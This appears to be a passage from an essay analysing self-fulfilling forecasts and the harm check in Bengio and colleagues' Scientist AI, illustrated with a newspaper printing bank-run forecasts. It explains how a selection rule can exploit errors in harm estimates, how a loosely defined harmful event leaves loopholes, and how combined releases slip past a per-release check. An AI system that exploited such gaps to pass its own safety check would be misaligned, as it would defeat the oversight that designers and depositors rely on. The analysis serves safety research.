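The harm estimates come from the same predictor as the forecast, and when the harmful event is the run itself, the two are the same number. A self-consistent forecast of 10 per cent means that the predictor assigns a 10 per cent chance to a run after printing, so its harm estimate is also 10 per cent. If the predictor underestimates how nervous depositors are and the true chance is 40 per cent, both numbers are 30 points too low. The check can catch a harmful forecast whose effects the predictor estimates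 correctly, but it can't correct errors in those estimates.

Bengio and colleagues answer this concern with their safety theorem. It measures a predictor's danger by the harm that deploying it would be expected to cause under the Bayesian posterior, not by the predictor's own estimates. A predictor that persistently underestimates harm would therefore count as dangerous, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They also require training to give a minimum weight to the kinds of questions used in the harm check.

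The system in the theorem either releases one number or withholds it; its definition doesn't include choosing among several. The algebra would still work if designers redefined "dangerous" to include the selection rule, but they would need a new argument that dangerous predictors are rare. The existing argument relies on harm needing many coordinated mistakes, and a selection rule can make a single mistake matter more. If a system that can only veto forecasts underestimates the harm from printing 90 per cent, the mistake matters only when it was about to print 90. If the system instead picks whichever of 10, 60 and 90 looks safest, the same mistake may be the reason it prints 90.

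The same effect occurs when the errors are random. Suppose every candidate has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, and the predictor's estimates of the log-odds have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of three estimates will typically be about 7 per cent, and the lowest of 100 about 3 per cent. The more candidates the scaffold compares, the safer its choice looks, even though the real risk is still 10 per cent. This would matter most for whole articles, because the scaffold could compare a huge number of them. Re-estimating the chosen candidate's risk of harm with a separately trained predictor would remove much of the effect, unless both predictors made the same mistakes.

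### What counts as harm?

Even accurate harm estimates can lead to a bad choice if designers define the harmful event poorly. Suppose the bank is insolvent and the designers define harm as a run next month. The scaffold prints 10 per cent, depositors leave their savings in the bank, and the bank loses more of their money before it closes. If the designers had defined harm as depositors losing savings within two years, the scaffold might have printed 90 per cent.

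Bengio and colleagues regard the definition as a very difficult moral question for people to answer. They say a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but theirs doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the harm check and the safety analysis. The predictor isn't trained to avoid the event, so training doesn't reward it for exploiting loopholes in the wording. Designers can also describe the event in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several readings of it.

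This is a better defence of a veto than of a selection rule. If harm is poorly defined, a veto lets some harmful forecasts through but doesn't favour them, whereas a rule that ranks forecasts by predicted harm favours any whose harm falls outside the definition. This may rarely matter with three candidates, but a scaffold choosing among thousands of possible articles would be doing the kind of optimisation that Bengio and colleagues say an imperfect definition can't withstand.

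### When releases interact

The harm check tests one release at a time, with the scaffold assumed to treat every other question as it normally would. This can fail when either of two releases would be enough to cause harm. Suppose the newspaper is considering two articles, one forecasting a run and the other a cash shortage. The chance of a run is 5 per cent if it prints neither and 90 per cent if it prints at least one. If the predictor expects the newspaper to print the second article anyway, printing the first adds no harm. Likewise, if it expects the newspaper to print the first, printing the second adds no harm. Both articles therefore pass the check, and together they raise the chance of a run from 5 to 90 per cent.

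Printing neither article is also consistent with the check. If the predictor predicts that the newspaper will withhold one, it will also predict that printing the other does great harm. The scaffold therefore has two self-consistent plans, and the check on single releases doesn't determine which one it follows.

To account for combined effects, Bengio and colleagues limit the total harm from all releases. They suggest that designers could stay within this limit over a fixed period by dividing the permitted harm among the releases or keeping a running total, provided they can show how the separate effects combine. Neither method would help with the two articles, because each article's measured share of the harm is zero. The scaffold would have to compare the whole plan with complete silence. The safety theorem measures harm this way, but the calculation is much larger than the one for checking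 a single article.

### Who is responsible?

Khosrowi and colleagues argue that self-fulfilling predictions create new responsibilities. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms have focused far more on bias and discrimination than on these predictions, and Khosrowi and colleagues call on them to investigate and manage them.

The bank example shows why the usual fairness tests may not be enough. Suppose the newspaper prints a 10 per cent chance of a run for each of 100 family-owned banks and a 90 per cent chance for each of 100 foreign-owned banks that are otherwise identical. About 10 of the family-owned banks and 90 of the foreign-owned ones then have runs. An auditor checking whether the forecasts are equally well calibrated for both groups will find nothing wrong, even though the newspaper's choice caused the entire difference.

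Accuracy is therefore a poor defence for a newspaper whose 90 per cent forecast came true. Its responsibility depends on what would have happened if it had printed a different forecast that would also have come true, or none. Developers are responsible for the scoring rule and the training data, which can favour one fixed point without anyone noticing. The newspaper decides whether to publish, and with Scientist AI somebody also has to define the harmful event and set the threshold. If the newspaper knows that its forecasts can fulfil themselves, it is still responsible when it prints whichever one the model happens to produce. It has a better excuse if it couldn't have known that a 10 per cent forecast would also have come true, which is likely if it has only ever printed 90 per cent.

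Requirement 5.19 would make responsibility easier to trace. A useful record would list the candidate forecasts, the estimated harm of each, the selection rule and the person who approved it. The requirement doesn't specify who should do the auditing or what should happen if the auditor disagrees with the rule, but regulators could decide both.

Publishing the record immediately could defeat its purpose. A newspaper that prints "10 per cent, although 90 would also have come true" has released a different forecast, and depositors may react to it differently. The auditor may need to see the alternatives in private, with the record published only after the month ends.

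### Four designs and one bank

The table compares four AI system designs, using the example of a bank that has a 5 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. If the newspaper prints one, the chance follows the bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues. The two versions of Scientist AI differ only in their harm threshold, which is 0.5 for the version that abstains and 1 for the version that releases a forecast. The numbers assume that each system works as intended, and the last column lists what that requires.

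| Design | Printed forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Who selected the outcome | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor that maximises its logarithmic score | 97.3% | 93.7% | The developers, through the scoring rule, probably without meaning to | The best-scoring outcome must also be good for depositors, which it isn't here |
| Text predictor conditioned on people ignoring its output | 5% | 8.5% | The newspaper, by publishing a forecast meant for a world where nobody heeds it | The model must accept the premise without inferring a hostile takeover, other predictors must not bring the influence back, and depositors must react only mildly to the figure |
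| Scientist AI with abstention | None | 5% | The designers, through the lower harm threshold | The harm estimates must be accurate, and silence must be safe |
| Scientist AI with a released fixed point | 10% | 10% | The designers, through the higher threshold and the preference for lower predicted harm | The predictor must judge depositors' reactions correctly, the harmful event must cover what matters, and separate releases must not combine to do harm |
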